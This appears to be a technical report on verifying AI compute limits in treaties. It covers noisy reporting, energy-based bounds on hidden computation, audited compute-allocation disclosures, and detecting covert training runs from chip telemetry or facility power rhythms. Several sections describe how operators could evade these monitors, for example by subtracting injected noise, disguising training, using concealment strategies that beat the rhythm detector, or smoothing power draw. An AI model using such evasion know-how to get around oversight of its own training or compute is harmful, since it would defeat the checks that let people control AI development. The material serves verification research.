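Repeated reports weaken the protection because a rival can average out the noise. Suppose each weekly total carries fresh noise of about 10,000 chips, and the rival compares the average for the five weeks before the new job with the average for the job's first five weeks. The noise in the difference is only about 6,300 chips, so an increase of 22,000 chips is clear. The formal guarantee also weakens, since a job that appears in five reports, each with ε = 1, has a combined ε of 5.

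Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, and Chan, Shi and Song (2011), in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*, worked out how slowly the noise can grow when a counter publishes a new running total after every time step. For a data center, this total could be the number of chip-hours used since January 1, updated every hour. One hour's work affects every later total, so if the operator adds fresh noise to each one, the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of reports, T.

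Their solution groups the hours into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to the sum of each block. The running total after 13 hours is the sum of blocks of 8, 4 and 1. Each hour belongs to only one block of each length, so it affects few noisy sums, and each running total needs only a few of them. The error grows very slowly, roughly as (log T)^1.5/ε. Dwork, Naor and colleagues also proved that the error must grow at least as fast as log T with any method. Chan, Shi and Song gave a version that needs no end date, which would suit a treaty of unlimited duration.

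The table shows the noise in the running total, as a multiple of Δ/ε, for three methods applied to a year of reports. The block method's figure is for when the noise is worst, and the other two are for year's end.

| Method | 52 weekly reports | 8,760 hourly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every running total | 74 | 12,400 |
| Noise on each period's figure, then added up | 10 | 132 |
| Noise on blocks | 19 | 71 |

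For weekly reports, the block method is worse than simply adding noise to each week's figure. It pays off only when reports are frequent.

The figures in all three rows also hold only if the protected item affects a single period, but a computing job can run for weeks. To protect a customer who uses 500 chips for 30 days, the operator has to multiply the hourly noise by 720. At ε = 1, the block method's running total would be off by about 26 million chip-hours, more than a third of what a 10^26 run needs. A single annual total could protect the same customer with noise of about half a million chip-hours, roughly a fiftieth as much.

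### Who controls the noise?

A host state that adds the noise itself can use it to hide undeclared computing. Suppose the agreement allows noise of about 10,000 chips, and the operator runs an undeclared job of that size and subtracts 10,000 from every report. Each figure looks like a normal random draw, and the inspector has no true figure to compare it with. If the inspector adds the noise instead, it has to see the true figure first.

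Biswas and Cormode (2023), in *Interactive Proofs for Differentially Private Counting*, warn that whoever releases noisy statistics can tamper with them and blame the noise, and they give protocols for proving that the noise was generated correctly. In a scheme of this kind, the operator picks a secret random number and sends the inspector a commitment to it. The inspector replies with a random number of its own. The operator's software combines the two to generate the noise, so neither side can choose it alone. The software then proves that it followed the rule without revealing the noise or the true total. The proof covers only the calculation, so the inspector still has to trust the meter that supplied the reading.

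The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) solved a similar problem with agreed limits on hardware. It lets member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but Article IV restricts the sensors they carry. Photographs and video may have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimeters, so two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. The sensors must also be commercially available to all members.

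The treaty also stops the observed state from making the pictures worse. If that state supplies the aircraft, it must fit sensors with the full capability the treaty permits, including radar with a resolution no worse than six meters. Inspectors may examine the sensors, which is easier than checking a random number. A compute agreement could likewise set a minimum and a maximum for rounding or noise.

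Countries still argue over agreed limits when the technology changes. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a commission of the member states must certify new sensors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When Russia asked in 2016 to put digital sensors on one of its aircraft, some critics objected that it would gather more precise intelligence than other members could. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Compute reports would probably need revision more often, since each new generation of chips changes the conversion ratios and how much computing a percentage point represents.

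## Can totals reveal how much undeclared computing took place?

In compute accounting, the inspector subtracts a site's declared work from its total work and checks whether the remainder could contain a violation. In the first example, both figures came from the operator's own log, so an inspector who doesn't trust the log has to estimate them independently.

### Estimating both sides

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips. A difficulty for all three is that no simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation. Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software.

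The simplest approach is to count the hours in which chips were active, then convert the declared operations into hours as well:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

The declared training run in the first example used 200,000 chip-hours a day, or about 2.9 × 10^23 operations a day at 40% utilization. If the inspector also assumes 40%, the declared operations account for all 200,000 hours. If it assumes 50%, they account for only 160,000, and the other 40,000 hours a day look suspicious although the operator hid nothing. The opposite mistake is worse for the inspector. If it assumes 40% but the operator achieves 50%, the declared operations appear to account for all 200,000 hours even when 40,000 of them are undeclared. Over 90 days, those undeclared hours would amount to about 6.5 × 10^24 operations.

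The inspector therefore has a reason to assume high utilization, which raises the false-alarm rate for less efficient operators. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and helping operators reach it, perhaps for a fee. They concede that this help would be technology transfer, which is awkward to ask of a rival. But training runs commonly reach about 50% utilization already, so there is little efficiency left to transfer.

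Another approach is to estimate the operations from the chips' measured power draw. But chips often do the same calculation twice, because repeating it can be faster than fetching the stored result from memory. If repetition adds a third to the operations in a training run, an inspector who doesn't allow for it will find a quarter of the chips' work unexplained. The agreement could cap the amount of repetition, but banning it would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so its accounts are simpler.

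The remaining approach is to compare each job's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared work. This requires identifying the kind of work as well as the amount, which is a separate question. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) studies that question on single chips.

The choice of meter affects both accuracy and secrecy. A few standard electricity meters can record a whole site's power, but the inspector must subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring individual chips precisely could mean altering the servers to fit thousands of sensors. Meters on the power supply to each server are a compromise. Whichever meters are used, the detailed readings need not leave the building. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the meters' logs on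 site under the owner's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its own devices.

Verifying the declared computing requires more sensitive information than reporting the facility total. To confirm how many operations a declared job needed, the inspector needs a way to analyze the model, data and code, or to rerun part of the job. Special equipment could do this without showing the inspector the contents. So a host state that sends only a facility total must still allow some check of its declared work, or the inspector has no reliable figure to subtract from the total.

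### What an energy total can rule out

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computing could fit within an energy total. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of undeclared work that the power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of the most work the machine could have done in the same period. If β is 0.1, an operator could hide work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the inspector has already confirmed the declared work.

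Total energy does not determine the number of operations because operations use different amounts of energy. The total is the number of operations times the average energy of each, plus overhead such as cooling and the power idle chips draw. The same total could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. Over a longer record, random meter errors average out, but uncertainty about the energy per operation remains, and the amount of work it could conceal grows each day.

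Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. One A100 multiplied large tables of numbers in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory layout. Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Number format mattered most, typically changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. Input values changed it by a factor of 1.9, and memory layout by only 4%. The chip's voltage also matters, but the team could not control it, so they used physics to estimate its effect as a factor of about 1.5.

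Confirming the number format removes most of this variation. In the 16-bit format common in training, each operation still took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so one kilowatt-hour of computing could represent anything from 1.6 × 10^18 to 3.3 × 10^18 operations. Overhead added more uncertainty, because the A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts with no declared work running, partly depending on how recently it had been busy. Allowing for meter error widened this range to 41.2 watts.

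In a further experiment, the chip ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, and the researchers added more work in steps and recorded the additional energy used. They put the lowest energy use per added operation at 0.51 picojoules in an 8-bit format and 0.76 in the 16-bit one.

These figures go into a formula in which h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses:

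β(h) = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low)/r_extra + ΔP/(r_extra × F) and (1 − h) × γ

The first expression is the limit set by energy use. In it, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation uses, and r_extra is the least an undeclared one uses. ΔP is the uncertainty in overhead power, and F is the chip's peak speed, which is 312 trillion operations per second for an A100 in the 16-bit format. The second expression is the limit set by the capacity left over after the declared work. It includes γ, the peak speed for undeclared work divided by the peak speed for declared work, because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

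With the measured values, the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2(1 − h). More declared work makes the energy total less informative, but it also leaves less capacity free for undeclared work. The two limits meet when declared work uses 42% of capacity, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because its unit is the machine's capacity in the slower 16-bit format. In this worst case, the energy record does not rule out more undeclared work than the machine could have done at full capacity in its declared format.

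The 1.16 figure is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the conditions that most favor a cheater without showing that they can all occur together, and it uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers reached, it would be 0.91. To find out how much work could be hidden in practice, they ran pairs of jobs on a second A100. Both jobs in a pair used the same total energy, but one included undeclared work. Every job with undeclared work passed the energy test, and the largest amount hidden was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for a single A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

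The undeclared work in those trials used the 8-bit format, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider viable for training a frontier model from scratch. If the inspector is concerned only with 16-bit training, the upper bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66, which is still very loose.

### What further checks add

The inspector can lower β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the undeclared work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

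| What the inspector knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The energy total, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as part of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chips have work loaded throughout and are never cold | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips. Without it, β stays at about 1 even if the inspector reruns the declared work. No method of observing the clock is ready for use. The inspector's chips must also behave like the operator's. Three more A100s matched the first to within 2–3%, but the researchers did not test other chip models. If the mismatch were as large as they think possible between chips from different vendors, the 0.34 would rise to about 0.54.

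Most of the remaining improvement comes from the third row, which depends on an assumption about what the cheater is computing. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments were multiplications by zero, which produce nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured one layer of a real language model processing real text, in two configurations, and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times the earlier minimum. They don't claim that all useful computing uses that much energy. The 0.059 is a reasonable estimate of what an inspector might achieve against one kind of violation, but 0.41 is the only result that anyone has demonstrated by hiding work from an energy total.

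### From one chip to a data center

A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, could do about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed. If the single-chip results applied to the whole site, a β of 0.059 would allow about 4.6 × 10^25 undeclared operations, and a β of 0.41 would allow about 3.2 × 10^26.

At the 40% utilization assumed earlier for real training runs, the entire site could do only about 3.1 × 10^26 operations of training in 90 days. With β at 0.41, the energy total would therefore add almost nothing to the limit already set by the chip count. With β at 0.059, the operator could secretly train on the equivalent of about 15,000 chips. A 10^26 run would then take about 196 days, or half that if a second site of the same size hid the same number of chips.

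This scaling is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues give no version of their formula for a whole facility. An operator can distribute declared work among thousands of chips in many ways, and the right value of β depends on the distribution. The experiments also used an energy counter built into the chip. An external meter would include power conversion and cooling, which would make the overhead less certain and β larger. But because power can only change so quickly, an inspector might learn more from a detailed power record than from a total, though this would require asking the host state for the rapid power readings that reveal training steps.

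### Disclosures of how companies divide their computing

Company records can show what computing was for, which an energy total cannot. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The goal is to let companies prove that they are slowing down.

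An auditor would have to establish that the computing it can see matches the claimed allocation, and that the company has no other computing. Lifland argues that almost every restriction short of switching off the chips depends on both checks, including those that never mention computing. If a company promises to wait before using a new model internally, for example, the auditor has to know that none of the company's chips are running it.

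Lifland favors a cap on the computing used for AI research, such as 10% of a company's total. A limit on training runs alone would let researchers keep improving their algorithms, and capabilities could jump when training resumed. A cap on research is harder to verify from outside, because experiments come in all sizes and an energy meter measures only their combined energy use.

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal for disclosures every two weeks, the company would keep a database of every job, with its chip type, chip-hours and time window. Entries for research jobs would also include the owner, links to the code and datasets, and a record of any AI agent that started the job. Entries for work that serves customers would include the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation feeds into training. They would also include the text, unless the company has agreed not to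 retain it.

AI tools and human reviewers then decide which jobs contribute to AI capabilities. A job that does counts in full, even if it also improves safety. The company adds up the hours and publishes the results as shares of its total computing. The table gives Dean and Larsen's examples of a company before and after a slowdown.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
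| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer service counts toward capabilities if the company later trains on the conversations, which adds two percentage points to the first figure in the table.

The public would see little more than these shares, but a rival could combine them with an estimate of the company's fleet. If the company had a million H100-equivalents before the slowdown, the rival could infer that 660,000 were improving capabilities and 70,000 were idle. Individual training runs would be harder to detect from these shares than from site totals. If the company moved 100,000 chips from small experiments to one large run, the capabilities share would remain at 66%, so the run would be hidden whether it was permitted or forbidden.

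Auditors would have the database, and the public would also get short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, selected at random in proportion to their computing. If a tenth of that category's computing belonged under capabilities, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would also have to recognize the misclassification from the description.

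### What an error of 6% allows

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and they list at least seven ways to defeat it. They expect their 6% error figure to hold with further auditing, even against companies with strong incentives to cheat, but nobody has measured the error in a real audit. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

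The summary of the auditing measures does not specify what the 6% is a percentage of. The base is probably total computing, since all the published categories are shares of it. For a developer with a million H100-equivalents, the error would then be equivalent to the output of 60,000 chips. Those chips could do 840,000 chip-days of work in a two-week reporting period, or about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 48 days.

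The result is very different if the 6% applies only to the capabilities figure. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. For this developer, 15% is 150,000 chips, and 6% of that is 9,000 chips, which would need about 322 days for a 10^26 run. Any agreement that quoted an error rate would therefore have to state what the rate is a percentage of.

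On the first reading, a company that reported 15% under a 15% cap might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An error of six points hardly matters for checking whether a company has cut its capabilities work from 66% to 20%, but it matters a great deal when the company reports a share just below the cap.

The 6% is not comparable to the 0.059 from the energy study, though the values are close. The 0.059 is a share of the operations that chips could do at peak speed, which at 40% utilization corresponds to about 15% of the chips' time. The 6%, if its base is total computing, is a share of chip-hours. The 6% figure also depends on auditors being able to inspect the company's database, whereas an energy meter gives them no access to the company's records.

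### Rules that totals cannot check

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that totals are not enough. Cankaya expects that figures such as the FLOP used to train a model, or the division of computing between training and inference, would reveal little about covert violations of the rules states might want. The paper gives five examples of such rules:

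1. Developers keep their models' reasoning in a form that people can read and monitor.
2. Developers report AI systems during and after training, and lodge commitments to each saved version of a model with an independent body.
3. Developers may use only approved AI systems, even internally.
4. Nobody may use AI for listed purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.
5. Leaders in AI research and governance hold regular safety summits.

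The objection holds for the first, third and fourth rules. A model that reasons in readable text can use the same amount of computing as one that does not. An approved model and an unapproved one can take the same amount of computing to run, and the number of operations needed to produce an answer does not depend on whether the user is a fraudster. Totals help somewhat with the second rule, since a large unexplained remainder could be an unreported training run, but they can't show that a reported version is genuine. The fifth rule does not require monitoring chips.

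All five examples, however, are rules about what AI systems are like or what people do with them. Agreements can also limit quantities, and totals are much more useful for checking those limits. If a site did more work than its declared chips could have done, it must have more chips than it declared. To check a cap on a country's combined training, an inspector needs a total that counts training separately from other work.

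A total can sometimes prove compliance with a limit on individual training runs, but it cannot prove a violation. If a site did no more than 5 × 10^25 operations of any kind in a year, no run there exceeded a limit of 10^26. If it did 8 × 10^26, the work might have been one forbidden run or 40 permitted ones. The total at a large AI data center will usually be above the limit, so the inspector would need a breakdown by job. A cap on research computing also requires a breakdown, because the published research share is only as reliable as the classification of thousands of separate jobs.

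Cankaya proposes that the operator record every job and keep the records inside the facility, where an inspector could have random samples checked. This design still needs resource accounting to show that no chips were doing unrecorded work, so it is compatible with Lifland's argument. An inspector cannot rely on detailed checks of declared work without some assurance about undeclared work, but most rules about models and their uses require more than that assurance.

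Forbidden training and forbidden use also require very different amounts of computing. A forbidden training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so an accurate total has some chance of exposing it. A forbidden use may need so few chips that a total would probably miss it. Ten chips running a model with 200 billion active parameters at 10% utilization could produce about 216 million tokens a day, enough for a large influence campaign. Even a perfectly accurate total for a million chips would not show what the text said or who received it.

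## Can a facility-level signal reveal a forbidden training run?

An energy total shows how much electricity the chips used but not what they used it for. But training and inference draw power in different patterns, and researchers have used those patterns to tell the two apart on single chips. An inspector would rather put one meter on a building than a probe on each of 20,000 chips. Four studies published in 2026 give a rough idea of how much of the pattern is still detectable when power is measured for the whole building.

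### Recognizing training on a single chip

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included ordinary training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and training disguised as other work. A classifier, a program that learns categories from examples, labeled each 30-second stretch as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time and mislabeled 3.1% of non-training work as training.

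Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them. The final classifier recognized every disguise it had been trained on. It detected 92% of unfamiliar disguises on average, but only 43–87% of the hardest ones, which exploited inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. No experiment used more than eight chips.

The operator's own software reads these counters and could report false values, so the results hold only with tamper-proof hardware that engineers still have to develop. Rahman and Tajdari call the counters privacy-preserving because they contain no model weights or training data. Leaving these out may satisfy a cloud customer, but not a host state that wants to keep a model's design from a rival.

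For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that draws less power than the rest of the training cycle and doesn't occur in inference.

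Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on the other three detected the disguised training at least 99% of the time. For the fourth, the detection rate was 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule. They wrote that rule specifically for this disguise, so the higher rate is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new one. The disguised runs processed 28–69% fewer tokens per second than ordinary ones, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

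Kimpson took the opposite approach and trained a model only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. The inspector then needs no examples of forbidden training or of disguises. From 23.4 hours of recordings of electrical current, the model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work it raised one false alarm. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 20,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour.

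The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training with no sign of a problem.

Slower measurement reduced accuracy only slightly in these experiments. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell from 97% to 95%. But that still left about 38,000 readings a second, while a meter that an inspector could realistically add to a building's power supply might take ten a second.

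### The rhythm of a training run

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a facility-level power meter taking ten readings a second could still detect training. At that rate, the readings lose the details of a single chip's work but keep the rhythm that all the chips in a large training run share.

The rhythm arises because chips use less power when they stop computing to exchange results. Every chip has to wait for the others, so thousands of them stop almost in unison, and the whole building's power use falls and rises with them. Kimpson and colleagues assume that this happens about once a second.

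During inference, the chips serve many users at once, and requests join and leave the queue at every step. Power use fluctuates, sometimes by more than in training, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies and lack the regular rhythm of training.

Electrical engineers already treat the power swings from training as a problem. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues) describes them in jobs that use tens of thousands of chips. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, has observed large computing sites causing significant oscillations within seconds (*Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). So there is good evidence that fast power swings in real buildings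 reach the outside, although NERC's report does not tie them to individual training runs.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm is hard to find because it changes. One overheated chip or congested cable can slow every step by tens of percent, for anything from seconds to hours. This spreads the signal over several frequencies, so a test that looks for a strong signal at one fixed frequency fails.

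Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their detector works on five minutes of power readings at a time:

1. It cuts the readings into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds.
2. For each segment, it measures how strong the power swings are in 23 narrow frequency bands, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It looks for the path through the segments that stays on the strongest swings without jumping around too much.

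The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [Σ L(j, k_j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

Here N is the number of segments and k_j is the band the path occupies in segment j. L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that band's strength to the segment's median strength, so a band 7.4 times as strong as the median adds 2 points. Each move to a neighboring band subtracts λ, which is set to 1. A training run's rhythm changes gradually, so a path can follow it and keep a high score. In inference, the strongest band changes at random, so a path either loses points by jumping between bands or gains little by staying in weak ones. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

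The detector reports training if V exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would exceed it. In one example, a window of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

The tests simulated buildings in which one large job used 90% of the AI chips' peak power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. When the large job was training and the operator did not try to hide it, the detector found it in every window with moderate drift and in at least 96% of windows with the strongest drift. The better of two fixed-frequency tests found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift.

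The forbidden run does not have to dominate the site this much to be detected. In a separate test, a training run that drew half the load alongside unrelated work was detected every time. The 8,300-chip run in the earlier example occupies about 42% of its site, slightly less than the half tested.

### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who know exactly how the detector works. They tried eight concealment strategies at 46 settings in total, and the detector still found at least 95% of training windows at 43 of those settings. The most effective strategy was a variant they tested separately, which hid 73% of windows.

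A training run lasts for many windows, though, so the inspector can accumulate evidence. Each window gets a value p, roughly the share of 5,000 innocent windows that scored at least as high. The detector multiplies its running evidence by 1/(2√p), so a score in the top 1% of innocent scores multiplies the evidence by 5, while a middling score multiplies it by 0.7. The detector raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five top-1% scores in a row, which take 25 minutes, would be enough. If the windows are independent, this rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 0.1% however long the inspector watches. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

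Against the most effective strategy, the rule caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would add almost nothing, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not grow on average, so the rule would probably never catch them. The detection probability for a 29-day run therefore stays at about 87%. It would approach 100% if each day gave the inspector an independent chance of detection.

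Hiding a training run takes extra computing. In small-scale tests on a real chip, the most effective strategy needed 93% more computing to train a model equally well. Another strategy needed 267% more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours. With 93% more computing, the 29-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 56 days. These figures come from a model with only 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Adjusting the training settings lowered the 93% to 81%, so a determined operator might find a way to hide a run with even less extra computing.

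### Simulated data and false matches

All the power readings in the facility study came from a simulation. The training part follows a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study how AI data centers affect the grid. They used published measurements to set the power to cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second and fall by about 30% during communication. They had no public measurements from the newest data centers to check the model against. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings either.

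Measurements of a few chips cannot fill this gap. A single A100 does not have to wait for other chips, and its power draw varied rhythmically by only about 0.4%. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) contains readings from H100 chips every tenth of a second, but its figures for a whole facility also come from a model. Real training could be easier to detect than simulated training, since Jensen and colleagues describe power drops of 80% rather than 30%. But real inference could also be more regular than simulated inference, which would raise the false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real multi-chip system from outside.

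Other equipment and programs can draw power in the same rhythm as training. The researchers simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a power controller that switches up and down and an inference service that receives requests in regular pulses. The detector classified each one as training in at least 97% of tests. A better detector would not solve this, because a power meter cannot distinguish two activities that draw power in the same way. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look but does not prove a violation.

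Permitted training causes the same difficulty. If a site may run training jobs below 10^26 FLOP, the rhythm will often be present, and the detector can't tell how large a job is. The inspector would need a separate measure of how much computing was done, and energy use gives only a loose bound on that, as the earlier study by Kimpson and colleagues found. Rhythm detection is much more useful at a site that has declared only inference, where any large training run would be a violation.

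Efforts to protect the grid may also remove the signal. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype power supply with batteries that spreads a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software the company already uses on training jobs for a similar purpose. A meter on the building's supply might then record an almost flat line even though the operator did not intend to hide anything. The inspector could put a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, but if the equipment is inside the racks, this means many more meters and more detailed readings for the host state to protect.

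### The slowest meter that still works

Kimpson and colleagues repeated their test with slower meters. The table shows how often the detector, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, found a training run that the operator did not try to hide.

| Readings per second | Time over which each reading is averaged | Training detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 20 | Half a second | 94% |
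| 20 | One second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| One every two seconds | None | No better than chance |

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Averaging is harmful because the high and low phases cancel. If power rises and falls f times a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the share of the swing that remains is

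|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If the signal swings once a second, averaging it over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over exactly one second removes it completely because each reading covers one full cycle. Averaging over an hour leaves at most 0.009%, and one reading per hour could not show a one-second rhythm anyway.

Hourly totals show when a large, steady job starts and stops, but not whether it is training. At hourly resolution, training looks like a large and fairly constant industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). A long batch of inference, such as processing a large archive of documents, could look the same.

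Many existing meters may be only slightly too slow. *Green500* (2026) describes Kuma, a cluster of 336 H100 chips, where the meter in each rack samples power 4,000 times a second, which is fast enough for the detector, but reports it only once a second, which is too slow. Data centers may also get faster instruments for other reasons. NERC's May 2026 alert on large computing loads calls for high-resolution recording of electrical faults, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*.

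The limit of two readings a second applies to a rhythm of about one cycle a second, and some real runs are slower. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment on a published power trace whose largest dips came every 22 seconds, and the hypothetical run described earlier has a 12-second step. Both are outside the range of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds that Kimpson and colleagues searched. An inspector could search for slower rhythms by analyzing longer segments. A reading every ten seconds would be enough to capture a 22-second cycle, but an hourly total would miss it.

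### Why the analysis has to happen on site

Once averaging has removed a periodic pattern, no later analysis can recover it, so the detector has to process the fine-grained readings before anyone reduces the data.

Sending those readings to the inspector would reveal too much. A meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 a day, enough to show when each training run took place and how long its steps lasted.

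If a device at the data center analyzed the readings instead, it could send one yes/no answer a day. A rival would learn less from that answer than from 24 hourly totals, and the inspector would be more likely to detect a hidden training run. For this violation, the host state can therefore send less data without making detection worse, if both sides trust the device. The path the device finds would have to stay on the device along with the raw readings, because the path shows the length of the training steps.

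The device also needs a threshold suited to the site. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs with simulated data, but a real inspector would have to use recordings made while the building had no large training run under way, or artificial recordings generated from the building's own readings. Recordings of normal work are sensitive too, so this calibration should also take place on site. The inspector would need some independent assurance about what the chips were doing during calibration, because if the operator trained a model then, the threshold could end up too high to flag the same kind of run later.

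## How does a threshold flag work, and what does it give away?

A threshold flag reduces a day of detailed readings to one yes/no answer. The device reports "yes" when the reading reaches the alarm setting. Because no meter is exact, this setting usually has to be somewhat higher than the legal limit, which is the amount of computing the agreement allows.

### Choosing the alarm setting

Suppose an agreement lets a site with 100,000 chips keep at most 50,000 of them busy, averaged over each day. The meter's error changes randomly from day to day and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000 chips. The table compares an honest site that runs exactly at the limit with a cheating site that keeps 56,000 chips busy.

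| Alarm setting (busy chips) | Honest site flagged, per day | Cheating site flagged, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 52,000 | 16% | 98% |
| 54,000 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 56,000 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 58,000 | 0.003% | 16% |

Raising the setting always reduces false alarms but misses more violations. A more accurate meter reduces both. With an error of 1,000 chips and a setting of 53,000, the false-alarm rate would be 0.13% and the detection rate 99.9%. The operator can also reduce false alarms by staying below the limit. At a setting of 54,000, a site that keeps only 48,000 chips busy has a 0.13% chance of a false alarm each day instead of 2.3%, but it gives up computing that the agreement allows.

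The false-alarm rate has to be very low because inspectors run so many tests. The detector that looks for the rhythm of training has a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, so 500 sites would raise about 1,440 false alarms a day. Testing each site once a day at a 0.1% rate would reduce that to one every two days on average. If inspectors monitored individual chips at the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's experiment, a single site with 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

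Nuclear experts have faced the same problem. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) propose automatic instruments for uranium enrichment plants, with alarms that would prompt surprise inspections. They insist on "extraordinarily low false alarm rates" because, they argue, the inspectors' credibility depends on such inspections being extremely rare.

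If inspectors could tolerate one false alarm a year across all 500 sites, each daily test could have a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 182,500, which in the example means setting the threshold at about 58,800 chips. A site that kept 54,000 chips busy, 8% over the limit, would then run for about four months on average before being flagged.

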